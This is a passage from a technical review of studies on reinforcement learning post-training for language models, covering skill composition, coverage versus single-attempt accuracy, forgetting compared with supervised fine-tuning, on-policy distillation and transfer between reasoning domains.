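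Reinforcement learning on single functions raised Level 1 accuracy to about 90%, but Level 2 accuracy stayed below 25% and accuracy at deeper levels stayed near zero. When the training included pairs of functions, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4, even though the model never trained on more than two functions at once.

In a control experiment, repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning on the same Level 2 problems raised Level 3 accuracy by less than one percentage point. Rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both train the model on its own correct attempts, but reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely and updates the model much more often. The experiment does not show which of these differences matters.

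The researchers also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the errors on Level 3 problems. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model ignored the composition in more than half of its responses and misread it in most of the rest. Afterwards, it never ignored the composition, and 55% of responses failed because it applied an individual function incorrectly. A model that always combined functions correctly and applied each one with 90% accuracy would solve about 73% of Level 3 problems if its errors were independent. The actual score was about 30%, perhaps partly because functions such as doubling produce longer strings, which make the next function harder to apply.

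The training also transferred to Countdown, the number puzzle that Zhou and Li used. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the string functions and the simplest Countdown puzzles, then used reinforcement learning only on strings. On three-number puzzles, accuracy was about 17% before reinforcement learning, 20% after training on single functions, and 35% after training that included pairs of functions. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not to solve the simplest Countdown puzzles failed completely. The training seems to transfer a general habit of carrying a calculation through several steps, which helps only if the model can do the individual steps.

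### Whether the combined skill was new

When Yuan and colleagues gave the models more attempts, the advantage of training on pairs shrank at Levels 1 and 2, as it had in the study by Yue and colleagues. At Level 5, it grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had found only sharpening because they trained and tested models on problems that the base models could already solve.

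If the trained model's lead grows with the number of attempts, the base model has not caught up within the range tested, but it may still have the skill. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and the trained model solves it once in 100. The trained model leads by about one point with a single attempt and by 99 points with 1,024. With a million attempts, both would almost certainly solve it.

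Before reinforcement learning, the model already solved about 5% of Level 3 problems. Llama had almost certainly seen nested function calls in ordinary code, though never these particular functions. Reinforcement learning probably made an existing but unreliable procedure dependable, and the model could then apply it to longer problems. Whether or not this counts as a new skill, the training increased coverage at every budget the researchers tested.

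*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) controlled the pretraining as well. The researchers pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then gave it a harder task and rewarded only the final answer. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped early on, then levelled off. The result makes it less likely that hidden pretraining data explains such gains, but the model learned only an artificial rewriting system.

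### Mastering both parts

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, varied which skills the model had before reinforcement learning. They created thousands of biographies of fictional people. The model memorized some facts in training and received others in the prompt. In one example, the model has to give the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to remember who the partner is and what the partner's occupation is.

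The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B in two ways. One version learned to answer questions from memory and questions from the prompt, but saw none that required both. The other trained directly on mixed questions. The mixed test contained familiar sequences of relationships, new sequences of familiar relationships, and sequences with a relationship that had not appeared in any training question:

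| Supervised training | Familiar sequences | New sequences | New relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Mixed questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

The model that trained on mixed questions did far better on the kinds it had practised but slightly worse on new relationships. (An appendix gives 7.8% instead of 18.4% for that last score, which would make the drop larger.)

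The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with 12,800 mixed questions. The model that had learned the two skills separately nearly doubled its scores on all three kinds of question. Models that had learned only one skill improved much less. Models that had begun with a small amount of supervised training on mixed questions started with scores similar to those of the model with both skills but barely improved, so a model's starting score did not predict how much it would gain.

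Mastering both skills first made a large difference to how well models learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues say that reinforcement learning combines skills only when the model has first mastered both, which is a little too strong. Models with one skill also improved somewhat, and by more than those that had trained on mixed questions.

Coverage followed a similar pattern. When the model started with both separate skills, its advantage after reinforcement learning persisted up to 512 attempts. When it started with supervised training on mixed questions, the advantage disappeared by 32 attempts. That model already scored 90% on familiar sequences, so it had little room to improve on them, but it had plenty of room to improve on new relationships.

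### Training only on the parts

In both experiments, the model practised combining skills during reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practising the individual skills would be enough for a model to learn to combine them. The skills were operations on data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. A single-operation problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A problem with several operations might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

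The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences, for the same number of steps. Training on sequences improved performance on both kinds of problem. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations, but it helped only slightly with sequences of insertions and little or not at all with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. The pattern for mixed sequences also appeared in an OLMo model and a Llama model.

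The difference was largest when the model had to calculate several intermediate results separately and then combine them. All versions performed the individual operations almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the version trained on single operations quickly fell to near zero as the combined problems grew.

Accumulated errors explain part of this. A model that performs each operation correctly 98% of the time completes 30 in a row 55% of the time. At 99.5% accuracy, it does so 86% of the time. Partway through a sequence, the model may also encounter arrangements that did not occur in its training on single operations. The sequence-trained model's advantage is not explained solely by having trained on more operations in the same number of steps, because both models were about equally good at single operations.

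*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar problem in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training, and the data-structure results support this explanation.

Programming appears to be an exception. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which presents the DELTA programming tasks, trained models to write programs that simulate objects moving in boxes. Some test problems combined features that the models had not seen together, such as a box that both rotates and moves. On these problems, the share of programs that passed every test rose from near zero to 60–70%. The paper suggests that a programmer can combine such features by merging pieces of code, whereas a mathematical problem may require a new plan. Accuracy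 stayed near zero on problems with qualitatively different behavior, such as perfectly periodic motion.

The structure of a combination also affects how easily a model learns it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked a model's Countdown solutions during reinforcement learning. The model later solved puzzles with more numbers and used arrangements of operations that did not appear in training. It learned balanced expressions such as (4 × 7) − (9 − 5) before deeply nested ones, and still had trouble with nesting on the right, as in 60 − (4 × (2 + 7)).

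### When no complete solution appears

Two other studies found that reinforcement learning on combined problems can fail even when the model knows all the parts. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Without those examples, it produced no improvement, which the paper describes as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

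*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar failure with chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. Supervised training on compositions brought it to about 40%, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%, with half as many training tokens as the failed run.

The starting success rate may explain the conflict. The model in the original string experiment already solved about 5% of three-function problems, and presumably at least as many of the two-function problems it trained on. At a 5% success rate, a group of 16 rollouts has a 56% chance of containing a correct answer. At one in 10,000, the chance is 0.16%. The model could therefore start learning from two-function problems immediately, and the skill later carried over to longer chains. Direct training on long chains may have produced too few correct answers to learn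 from. But the studies also differ in other ways, and none varied only the starting success rate.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning begins. One is how often the model produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts. The other is how well it performs each step when the tester supplies the correct intermediate result, so that the model does not have to combine anything. Qu uses these measurements to predict what training can do:

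| Individual steps | Complete solutions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Common enough to sample | Training makes the model more reliable but adds little coverage. |
| Reliable | Very rare | Training can add coverage if some attempts succeed. Otherwise the model first needs examples or easier problems. |
| Unreliable | Very rare | The model first needs to learn the missing steps. |

In tests on artificial tasks with three small language models, some models could perform every step but did not improve with reinforcement learning because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised training on examples that combined the steps made reinforcement learning effective.

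In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the training data at each stage. They found that coverage at 128 attempts grew only when both pretraining had covered the task lightly enough to leave room for improvement and the reinforcement learning problems were neither easy for the model nor far beyond its ability. On tasks the base model already solved, its coverage caught up with the trained model's as the number of attempts increased.

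This could reconcile the string experiments with the losses on standard mathematics benchmarks, which resemble much of the pretraining text. ProRL's large gain on graph coloring is also consistent with it. But "edge of competence" explains little if researchers identify that edge only after seeing which training runs succeeded. Qu's proposal helps because it requires them to make a prediction beforehand.

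### Chaining real mathematics problems

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to real mathematics. They noticed that training problems quickly become too easy to provide a signal. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 problems from MATH, the share it solved in every rollout rose from near zero to over 50% within 50 steps and later to about 75%, leaving about 3,000 useful problems.

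Their method joins two problems so that the model needs the answer to one in order to solve the other. In their example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. These are 2 and 5, so the sum, X, is 7. The second asks the model to simplify

2((5p + 1) − 2p · 4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6p − 9)

The researchers replace the 1 in (5p + 1) with Y and state that Y is 6 less than X. The model must find X to recover the missing 1, and the expression then simplifies to 16p − 31.

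They then compared GRPO on ordinary problems with GRPO on the same number of chained ones. The mathematics score is the average pass@1 on four competition benchmarks, and the other score averages GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects:

| Qwen3 base model | Mathematics: ordinary | Mathematics: chained | Other subjects: ordinary | Other subjects: chained |
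|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 16.6% | 18.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 21.6% | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| 14 billion | 25.7% | 30.4% | 61.1% | 62.0% |
| 30 billion | 15.5% | 30.1% | 56.7% | 61.9% |

Training on chained problems helped models of every size tested, but the 30-billion-parameter result probably exaggerates the benefit. After training on ordinary problems, that model scored lower in mathematics than the 4-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the comparison run went badly. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with a curriculum that moved from single problems to chains of two and then three, which raised its mathematics score to 26.3%.

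These scores show better accuracy on ordinary mathematics and some transfer to other subjects, but they all measure single attempts, so they do not show wider coverage. Chaining may have helped simply by making easy problems hard enough to be useful again. Also, the answer to a chained problem is the original answer to its last part, so a model that remembers that part from pretraining could answer without solving the first part.

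Xu and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model by 6.6 points on chained problems, compared with 2.3 points on ordinary ones. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that practicing skills separately does not teach a model to combine them. A competition problem usually requires several connected steps, so ordinary mathematics training already includes practice in combining skills.

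### From invented tasks to large models

Across these experiments, reinforcement learning works best when a model can already perform the necessary steps and sometimes combines them correctly during training. There is little evidence that answer rewards alone can teach a model steps it can't yet perform. Yuan and colleagues consider random exploration an inefficient way to discover complex basic skills, though they do not claim that prior mastery is strictly necessary.

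Gains in coverage may be easier to achieve on invented tasks than in ordinary mathematics. String problems at every level can be solved by applying the functions in order from the inside out, so making that procedure more likely does not displace another method that some problems need. In competition mathematics, making one method more likely can displace another, and Liu's model of shared strategies predicts losses when this happens. A successful experiment with strings therefore cannot rule out the losses that other researchers measured on real problems.

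Most of these experiments also used models with at most 8 billion parameters and skills with clear boundaries. The skills needed for a research proof or a large software project are much harder to list, and a frontier model's pretraining may already have covered most of their common combinations. Yuan and colleagues describe their reliance on artificial tasks as a limitation and call for tests in mathematics, programming and science.

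The experiments are strongest as counterexamples to the claim that reinforcement learning never extends practical coverage, since a single well-controlled gain that the base model cannot match in a thousand attempts is enough to refute it. Estimating how often such gains occur in large models would require measuring the models' individual skills and complete solutions before training, then checking afterwards which problems they had become able or unable to solve.

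## Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning outside the training domain

Researchers usually find that reinforcement learning damages abilities outside the training domain less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, and some also find that it improves them. Most of these comparisons score one attempt per problem, so they measure transfer rather than coverage.

### Changed rules and changed pictures

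In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It was trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always included the current rules.

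The researchers also changed how the tasks looked. A model trained on black cards had to play with red ones, and a model trained on routes in New York had to follow 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads both text and images. In the main experiments, it first went through a round of SFT. From that shared starting point, one copy continued with SFT on expert answers while another switched to reinforcement learning with PPO, using the same amount of computation. During reinforcement learning, a verifier told the model when an answer was wrong and let it try again. The scores on the changed tasks, in percent, were:

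| Task | What changed | Shared start | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | Card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | Card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | Type of direction | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | Type of direction | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards shown as images | Card color | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
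| Navigation from images | City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The two rows with a new type of direction give the share of individual steps that were correct, and the other rows give the share of whole tasks completed. The last row covers only 18 routes. Reinforcement learning raised the number of completed routes from 3 to 14, while further SFT lowered it from 3 to 2.

Guessing among the permitted actions would score higher than 1.3%. The model probably kept answering "east" when the prompt asked for "left" or "right", rather than losing its ability to navigate. Chu and colleagues saw a similar failure when they began reinforcement learning from a checkpoint with too much SFT. That model kept following the training rule, and reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new one.

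The rule never changed during training, so a model could ignore it in the prompt without penalty under either method. SFT appears to have trained the model to do this, whereas reinforcement learning mostly preserved its tendency to use the instructions.

In the card game with new values, the gains from reinforcement learning were modest and depended on repeated checking. Training raised the model's score under the new rule by 6.0 points when it could submit up to ten answers per hand, but by only 0.5 points when it could submit one. The SFT examples contained no failed attempts or feedback, which might have put SFT at a disadvantage, but adding them did not prevent the decline. In the image version of the game, SFT did poorly even under the training rule, and none of the settings the researchers tried took it much beyond 30%, so that comparison is between reinforcement learning, which learned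 the task, and SFT, which did not.

Reinforcement learning also depended on an initial round of SFT. Without it, every attempt on the card game failed because the base model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier could not extract an answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed no such round, but it started from a different base model. The experiment therefore shows a benefit from switching to reinforcement learning after some SFT, not from skipping SFT.

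### Mathematics training tested on other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly released reasoning models on three groups of benchmarks: mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exams), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage.

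For each group, they calculated the average relative gain:

relative gain = average of [(score after training − score before) / score before]

They then divided the gain in another group by the gain in mathematics:

transfer index = 100 × relative gain in the other group / relative gain in mathematics

A positive index means that the model also improved on the other group of tasks. On the non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models in the main comparison had a negative index, while five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. The difference was smaller on other kinds of reasoning, where eight of the nine SFT models and all six reinforcement learning models had a positive index.

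The index can be misleading because it uses relative gains. The plain average of the four non-reasoning scores fell very slightly for SimpleRL-Zoo's 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its non-reasoning index is 104.5, which suggests that it improved as much on these tasks as in mathematics. Most of that index comes from CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, where the model's score rose from 0.3% to 1.3%.

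Dividing by the gain in mathematics can also hide large losses on other tasks. DAPO-32B, trained with reinforcement learning, and LIMO-32B, trained with SFT, have almost the same non-reasoning index, at −6.8 and −6.7. But DAPO's average score on non-reasoning tasks fell by 14.4 points, while LIMO's fell by only 3.3. DAPO's index was closer to zero than its losses alone would suggest because its mathematics scores started low and rose far more in relative terms. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, DAPO fell from 83.8% to 59.8%. Reinforcement learning can evidently cause large losses outside the training domain.

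Another difference is that all six reinforcement learning models in the survey began from pretrained models, while seven of the nine SFT models began from instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned models often had higher scores to begin with, so their scores could fall further. On HaluEval, a test of recognizing false statements, Qwen2.5-7B scores 17.2% before instruction tuning and 64.6% after it.

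Huan and colleagues therefore ran their own comparison, training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. Two others learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which can either reason at length before answering ("thinking mode") or answer more directly. The results, in percent, were:

| Test | Base model | SFT on thinking-mode solutions | SFT on direct solutions | Reinforcement learning |
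|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Medical exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Questions about passages (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
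| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Recognizing false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

### Gains and smaller losses

In this run, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score on every other test. The programming result is the most convincing sign of positive transfer, because the score rose by 10.9 points while both SFT models' scores fell. The science score rose more, by 15.1 points, but SFT on thinking-mode solutions raised it by nearly as much.

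The 55-point rise in planning probably comes from the models learning to state answers in a form that the scoring program accepts, much more than from better planning. The base model's 10.7% is lower than guessing would normally give on multiple-choice questions, and all three kinds of training raised the score to between 65% and 70%. Answer format could also explain part of the gain on CoQA, where the base model also started very low. On IFEval, reinforcement learning raised the score by less than a point, so it mostly preserved the model's existing ability.

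Some of the SFT losses may also come from the form of the answer. The official release of Qwen3-14B scores 90.5% on IFEval when it answers directly and 42.9% in thinking mode, and its HaluEval score falls from 70.7% to 5.5%. Both modes use the same parameters, so forgetting cannot explain these drops. In one example from Huan and colleagues, a user asks for a resignation email, and the model trained on thinking-mode solutions deliberates about the instructions, repeats itself for 3,120 tokens and never writes the email. It might still write one if prompted differently. However, SFT on direct solutions lowered the IFEval score just as much, so lengthy deliberation cannot explain all of the losses.

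A second comparison uses General-Reasoner, which was trained from Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning on questions from many subjects. Huan and colleagues made an SFT counterpart from the same base with 232,000 distilled examples from the General-Reasoner data. Averaged over the four non-reasoning tests, the base model scored 45.7%, General-Reasoner 45.9% and the SFT version 23.3%, despite the wider range of subjects in its training data. Almost all of General-Reasoner's advantage in the average therefore came from avoiding the SFT version's loss. Reinforcement learning still changed individual scores, raising HaluEval by 20 points and lowering MC-TACO by more than 16.

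Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, looked for changes in particular skills that an overall score might hide. They hand-picked problems from public datasets that each tested mainly one of five skills: calculating, listing all the possibilities, simulating a process, recalling a fact, and finding an error in given reasoning. After SFT on mathematics, models often became much better at one or two of these skills, such as calculating or finding errors, while others fell below the base model's level. Reinforcement learning kept the five skills more even. Both methods transferred weakly to non-reasoning tasks, where the advantage of reinforcement learning was mostly that it did less harm. This support is only partly independent, because the experiments follow the training set-up of Huan and colleagues and the two papers share an author.

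### Staying close to the base model

A possible reason for the smaller losses is that reinforcement learning changes the model less. Huan and colleagues compared their trained models' output probabilities with the base model's. SFT on direct solutions gave a KL divergence of 0.372 on mathematics problems and 0.283 on IFEval, compared with 0.084 and 0.019 for reinforcement learning. They also ranked each token their trained models wrote among the base model's choices. The average token had shifted by about one place after reinforcement learning and by more than ten after SFT on direct solutions.

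Huan and colleagues also measured changes in the models' internal activity, with less consistent results. They reduced the activity in each layer to the two directions in which it varied most, then measured how far its average position had moved. On non-reasoning tasks, the shift was 36.9 for reinforcement learning, 38.2 for SFT on thinking-mode solutions and 113.7 for SFT on direct solutions. The reinforcement learning model scored best on those tasks, but the model trained on thinking-mode solutions scored worst, despite nearly the same shift. By this measure, at least, the size of the internal change does not predict how much performance a model loses on these tasks.

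Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets, whichever method trained it. For each prompt, they use

KL = sum over all responses of P_base(response) × log [P_base(response) / P_trained(response)]

and average the result over prompts. They began with a small neural network that looks at handwritten digits and has to name any digit that is even if the pictured one is even, and odd if it is odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are therefore all correct, and a network can master the task in many ways.

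Suppose the network starts by giving a picture of a 4 a 60% chance of being a 4, a 5% chance of being each other even digit, and a 20% chance of being odd. It can reach 98% accuracy on the new task by lowering the odd digits to 2% in total and scaling up the even ones proportionally, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.30. It can also reach 98% by naming 0 for nearly every even digit, with a probability of 97% on 0 and 0.25% on each of the other four, but this gives a divergence of about 4.05.

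Reinforcement learning tends towards solutions close to what the network already does. It rewards every correct answer equally, but the network more often samples the ones it already favors, so those receive most of the reinforcement. Supervised fine-tuning moves the network towards whatever answers the trainer supplies, even if they are far from the ones it would have given.

The network had also learned to recognize pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured forgetting by how much worse it became at this. Forgetting rose with KL divergence along nearly the same curve for both methods, and the curve accounted for 96% of the variation. The researchers then used SFT to train the network on the set of correct labels that required the smallest possible divergence, and it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers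 changed the divergence deliberately. But the network had only three layers, and nobody can calculate the ideal set of answers for a language model in the same way.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They then tested each trained model on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, general knowledge and programming. Reinforcement learning left scores on these benchmarks almost unchanged as accuracy on the new task rose, whereas SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. The reward included no KL penalty, so the training itself had kept the model close to its starting point. Divergence from that starting point explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, less than in the small network.

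This account explains why a model keeps its old abilities, but not why it improves at tasks it was not trained on. A model that never changed would have a divergence of zero and no gains. The rise in programming scores after mathematics training must have another cause, such as a habit of working in careful steps that helps in both subjects.

### Data, learning rate and sampling

Comparisons between reinforcement learning and SFT usually change several things at once. In their mathematics experiment, Huan and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, 50 times higher for SFT. The best rate differs between methods, so this may have been fair, but it may also have made SFT's performance losses larger than necessary. Shenfeld and colleagues reduced this problem by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing the best trade-offs between learning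 and forgetting that each method could reach. Reinforcement learning still achieved better trade-offs. A poor choice of learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though it could explain part of the gap in any one experiment.

The harm from ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to come mainly from unfamiliar training text rather than from imitation. Huan and colleagues' SFT models imitated another model, while their reinforcement learning model learned from its own attempts, so the models differed in both training text and algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by using SFT to imitate the outputs of a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. This version of SFT gave the same trade-off between accuracy on the new task and forgetting as reinforcement learning did.

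Reinforcement learning differs from SFT both in on-policy sampling (training on text that the current model writes) and in learning from failures. Experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that on-policy sampling better explains why it forgets less. They tested 1–0 REINFORCE, which reinforces a model's correct attempts and ignores its incorrect ones. Models trained this way stayed about as close to the base model as those trained with GRPO, which also learns from incorrect attempts. Models trained on a fixed set of responses forgot more.

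The quality of SFT data may account for some of the remaining gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that read images, proposes filtering the SFT examples to improve generalization. If filtering works broadly, comparisons that use unfiltered examples make SFT look weaker than it is. Greater variety alone does not seem to be enough, since adding failed attempts and corrections to the examples did not help in the card game. The number of parameters changed does not seem to explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, since Bai and colleagues found that the two methods changed similar proportions of them.

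### New solutions and lost abilities

These results seem to contradict the evidence on coverage, where SFT on a stronger model's solutions looks better than reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models derived from it, one trained with reinforcement learning and one that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The distilled model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts, while the model trained with reinforcement learning did so only when the number of attempts was small.

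*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) similarly finds that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of incorrect solutions, while SFT increased the variety of correct ones. It also maps each solution as a network of reasoning steps and finds that reinforcement learning concentrates the reasoning in fewer steps, while SFT spreads it across more. The paper argues that these differences explain why SFT followed by reinforcement learning works well.

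Both sets of findings can be true because they measure different things. A student model that imitates a teacher's unfamiliar steps can learn to solve a new class of mathematics problems, but imitation also changes its output probabilities a lot, which tends to damage unrelated abilities. Reinforcement learning starts from steps the student already takes, so it usually adds less and does less damage elsewhere. It can still make the student lose rare methods within the training domain, even if its average output has changed little.

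The survey by Huan and colleagues includes the distilled model from the coverage comparison. This model scored higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B in programming (55.3% versus 14.7%), science (53.0% versus 29.8%) and IFEval (46.3% versus 32.2%), but lower on questions about time (33.9% versus 46.6%). Distillation therefore does not always harm other abilities. But these gains are not all transfer from mathematics, because DeepSeek's training examples included other subjects.

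In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of new coverage alongside a lost ability. They removed one condition from each of a set of university mathematics theorems, which often made the statement false. The model had to produce a counterexample, and a program checked that the counterexample met the remaining conditions and violated the conclusion. For instance, if a statement holds only for finite groups and the word "finite" is removed, the model has to name an infinite group for which the statement fails.

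The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 counterexamples written by a stronger model, then continued with GRPO. They also tested whether it could recognize 347 true theorems as true:

| Model | Counterexamples: one attempt | Counterexamples: eight attempts | True theorems recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 49% | 27% |
| After SFT | 35% | 64% | 0% |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 50% | 67% | 65% |

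SFT raised coverage at eight attempts by 15 points but taught the model to offer a counterexample to every theorem, including true ones. When the researchers instead asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, the score fell only from 36% to 21%, so part of the loss was a response to the style of prompt used in training. Some of the coverage gain may come from the model learning to write counterexamples it could already find, since the share of responses in a valid format rose from 45% to 100%.

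Reinforcement learning repaired the damage even though all of its training statements were false as well, but the result depended on the reward. In the version in the table, the model earned a point only for breaking the conclusion and lost one if the verifier could not read the answer. A second version gave partial credit for meeting the remaining conditions and penalized the model for giving up. It did just as well on counterexamples but recognized only 34% of true theorems, 31 points below the first version, because its reward gave the model more incentive to propose a counterexample in every case. The choice of reinforcement learning over SFT therefore does not by itself determine what happens to a neighboring ability.

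### Separating the teacher from the method

In ordinary distillation, the student learns from a stronger model and from text that it did not write. On-policy distillation separates these two features. The student writes its own solution, as in reinforcement learning, and the teacher then judges every token in it. The advantage of a token is

advantage = log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)

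where both probabilities depend on the text so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 20%, the advantage is log 3, or about +1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is about −1.39.

In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) used this method with various students and teachers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems that it had failed in all four test attempts and, in a separate experiment, only on problems that it had solved in all four. The student averaged 41.4% on six mathematics tests in both cases. A model trained with GRPO usually learns nothing from either kind of problem, but the teacher's judgments carry information about each step even when the teacher cannot solve the problem.

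How much the student improved outside the subject of its training prompts depended on whether it shared a base model with the teacher. Teachers that did had typically been produced from the student's own checkpoint by reinforcement learning. Training with such a teacher on mathematics prompts alone brought the student close to the teacher's level in programming, and training on programming or science prompts also improved its mathematics. Teachers with a different base model helped mainly in the subject of the prompts. They could also be worse teachers overall, even when they were more accurate. The 7-billion-parameter Polaris, which shared the student's base model, produced a much better student than the more accurate 14-billion-parameter Light-R1.

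This fits the idea that changes close to a model's existing behavior carry over more widely, though Li and colleagues compared particular pairs of models that also differed in other ways. It also limits what we can conclude from the good results about learning from a stronger model, because a teacher made from the student's own checkpoint passes on what a near-copy of the student had already learned through reinforcement learning.

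The teacher could also make the student worse. Two of the teachers, JustRL and Nvidia's ProRL model, came from the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model used as the student. ProRL had trained on science as well as mathematics, and it raised the student's GPQA score with both science and mathematics prompts. JustRL had trained on mathematics and was worse at science than the student, and it lowered the student's GPQA score with both kinds of prompt.

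On-policy sampling was the same in both cases, so it alone cannot protect abilities outside the training domain. JustRL's lower science score also supports this conclusion. If JustRL and the student started from the same checkpoint, JustRL's science score fell during reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the student then acquired this weakness from JustRL, its teacher.

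## Transfer between kinds of reasoning problem

Reinforcement learning on mathematics sometimes also improves a model's performance in programming or science. Several groups have studied which subjects help which by training copies of the same model on different subjects and testing every copy on all of them. The results form a table with a row for each training subject and a column for each test subject. Cells where the training and test subjects match show ordinary learning, and the rest show transfer.

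Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from each of four domains. The science problems were multiple-choice questions. The logic problems were knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. The puzzle domain mixed 36 other kinds of task. The changes in accuracy from the first training step to the last, in percentage points, were:

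| Training domain | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training raised the MATH500 score by at least 18 points, whereas logic and puzzle scores rose a lot only when the model trained on those domains. Mathematics scores gained the most from training on other subjects. Training on mathematics did not help other subjects especially well, and it raised the science score less than training on logic or puzzles did.

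### Common and uncommon domains

Cheng, Hao and colleagues had already reported a similar split across six domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Their collection, Guru, contains 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. In a simulation problem, the model must work out a program's output, or the input it received, without running the program. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time.

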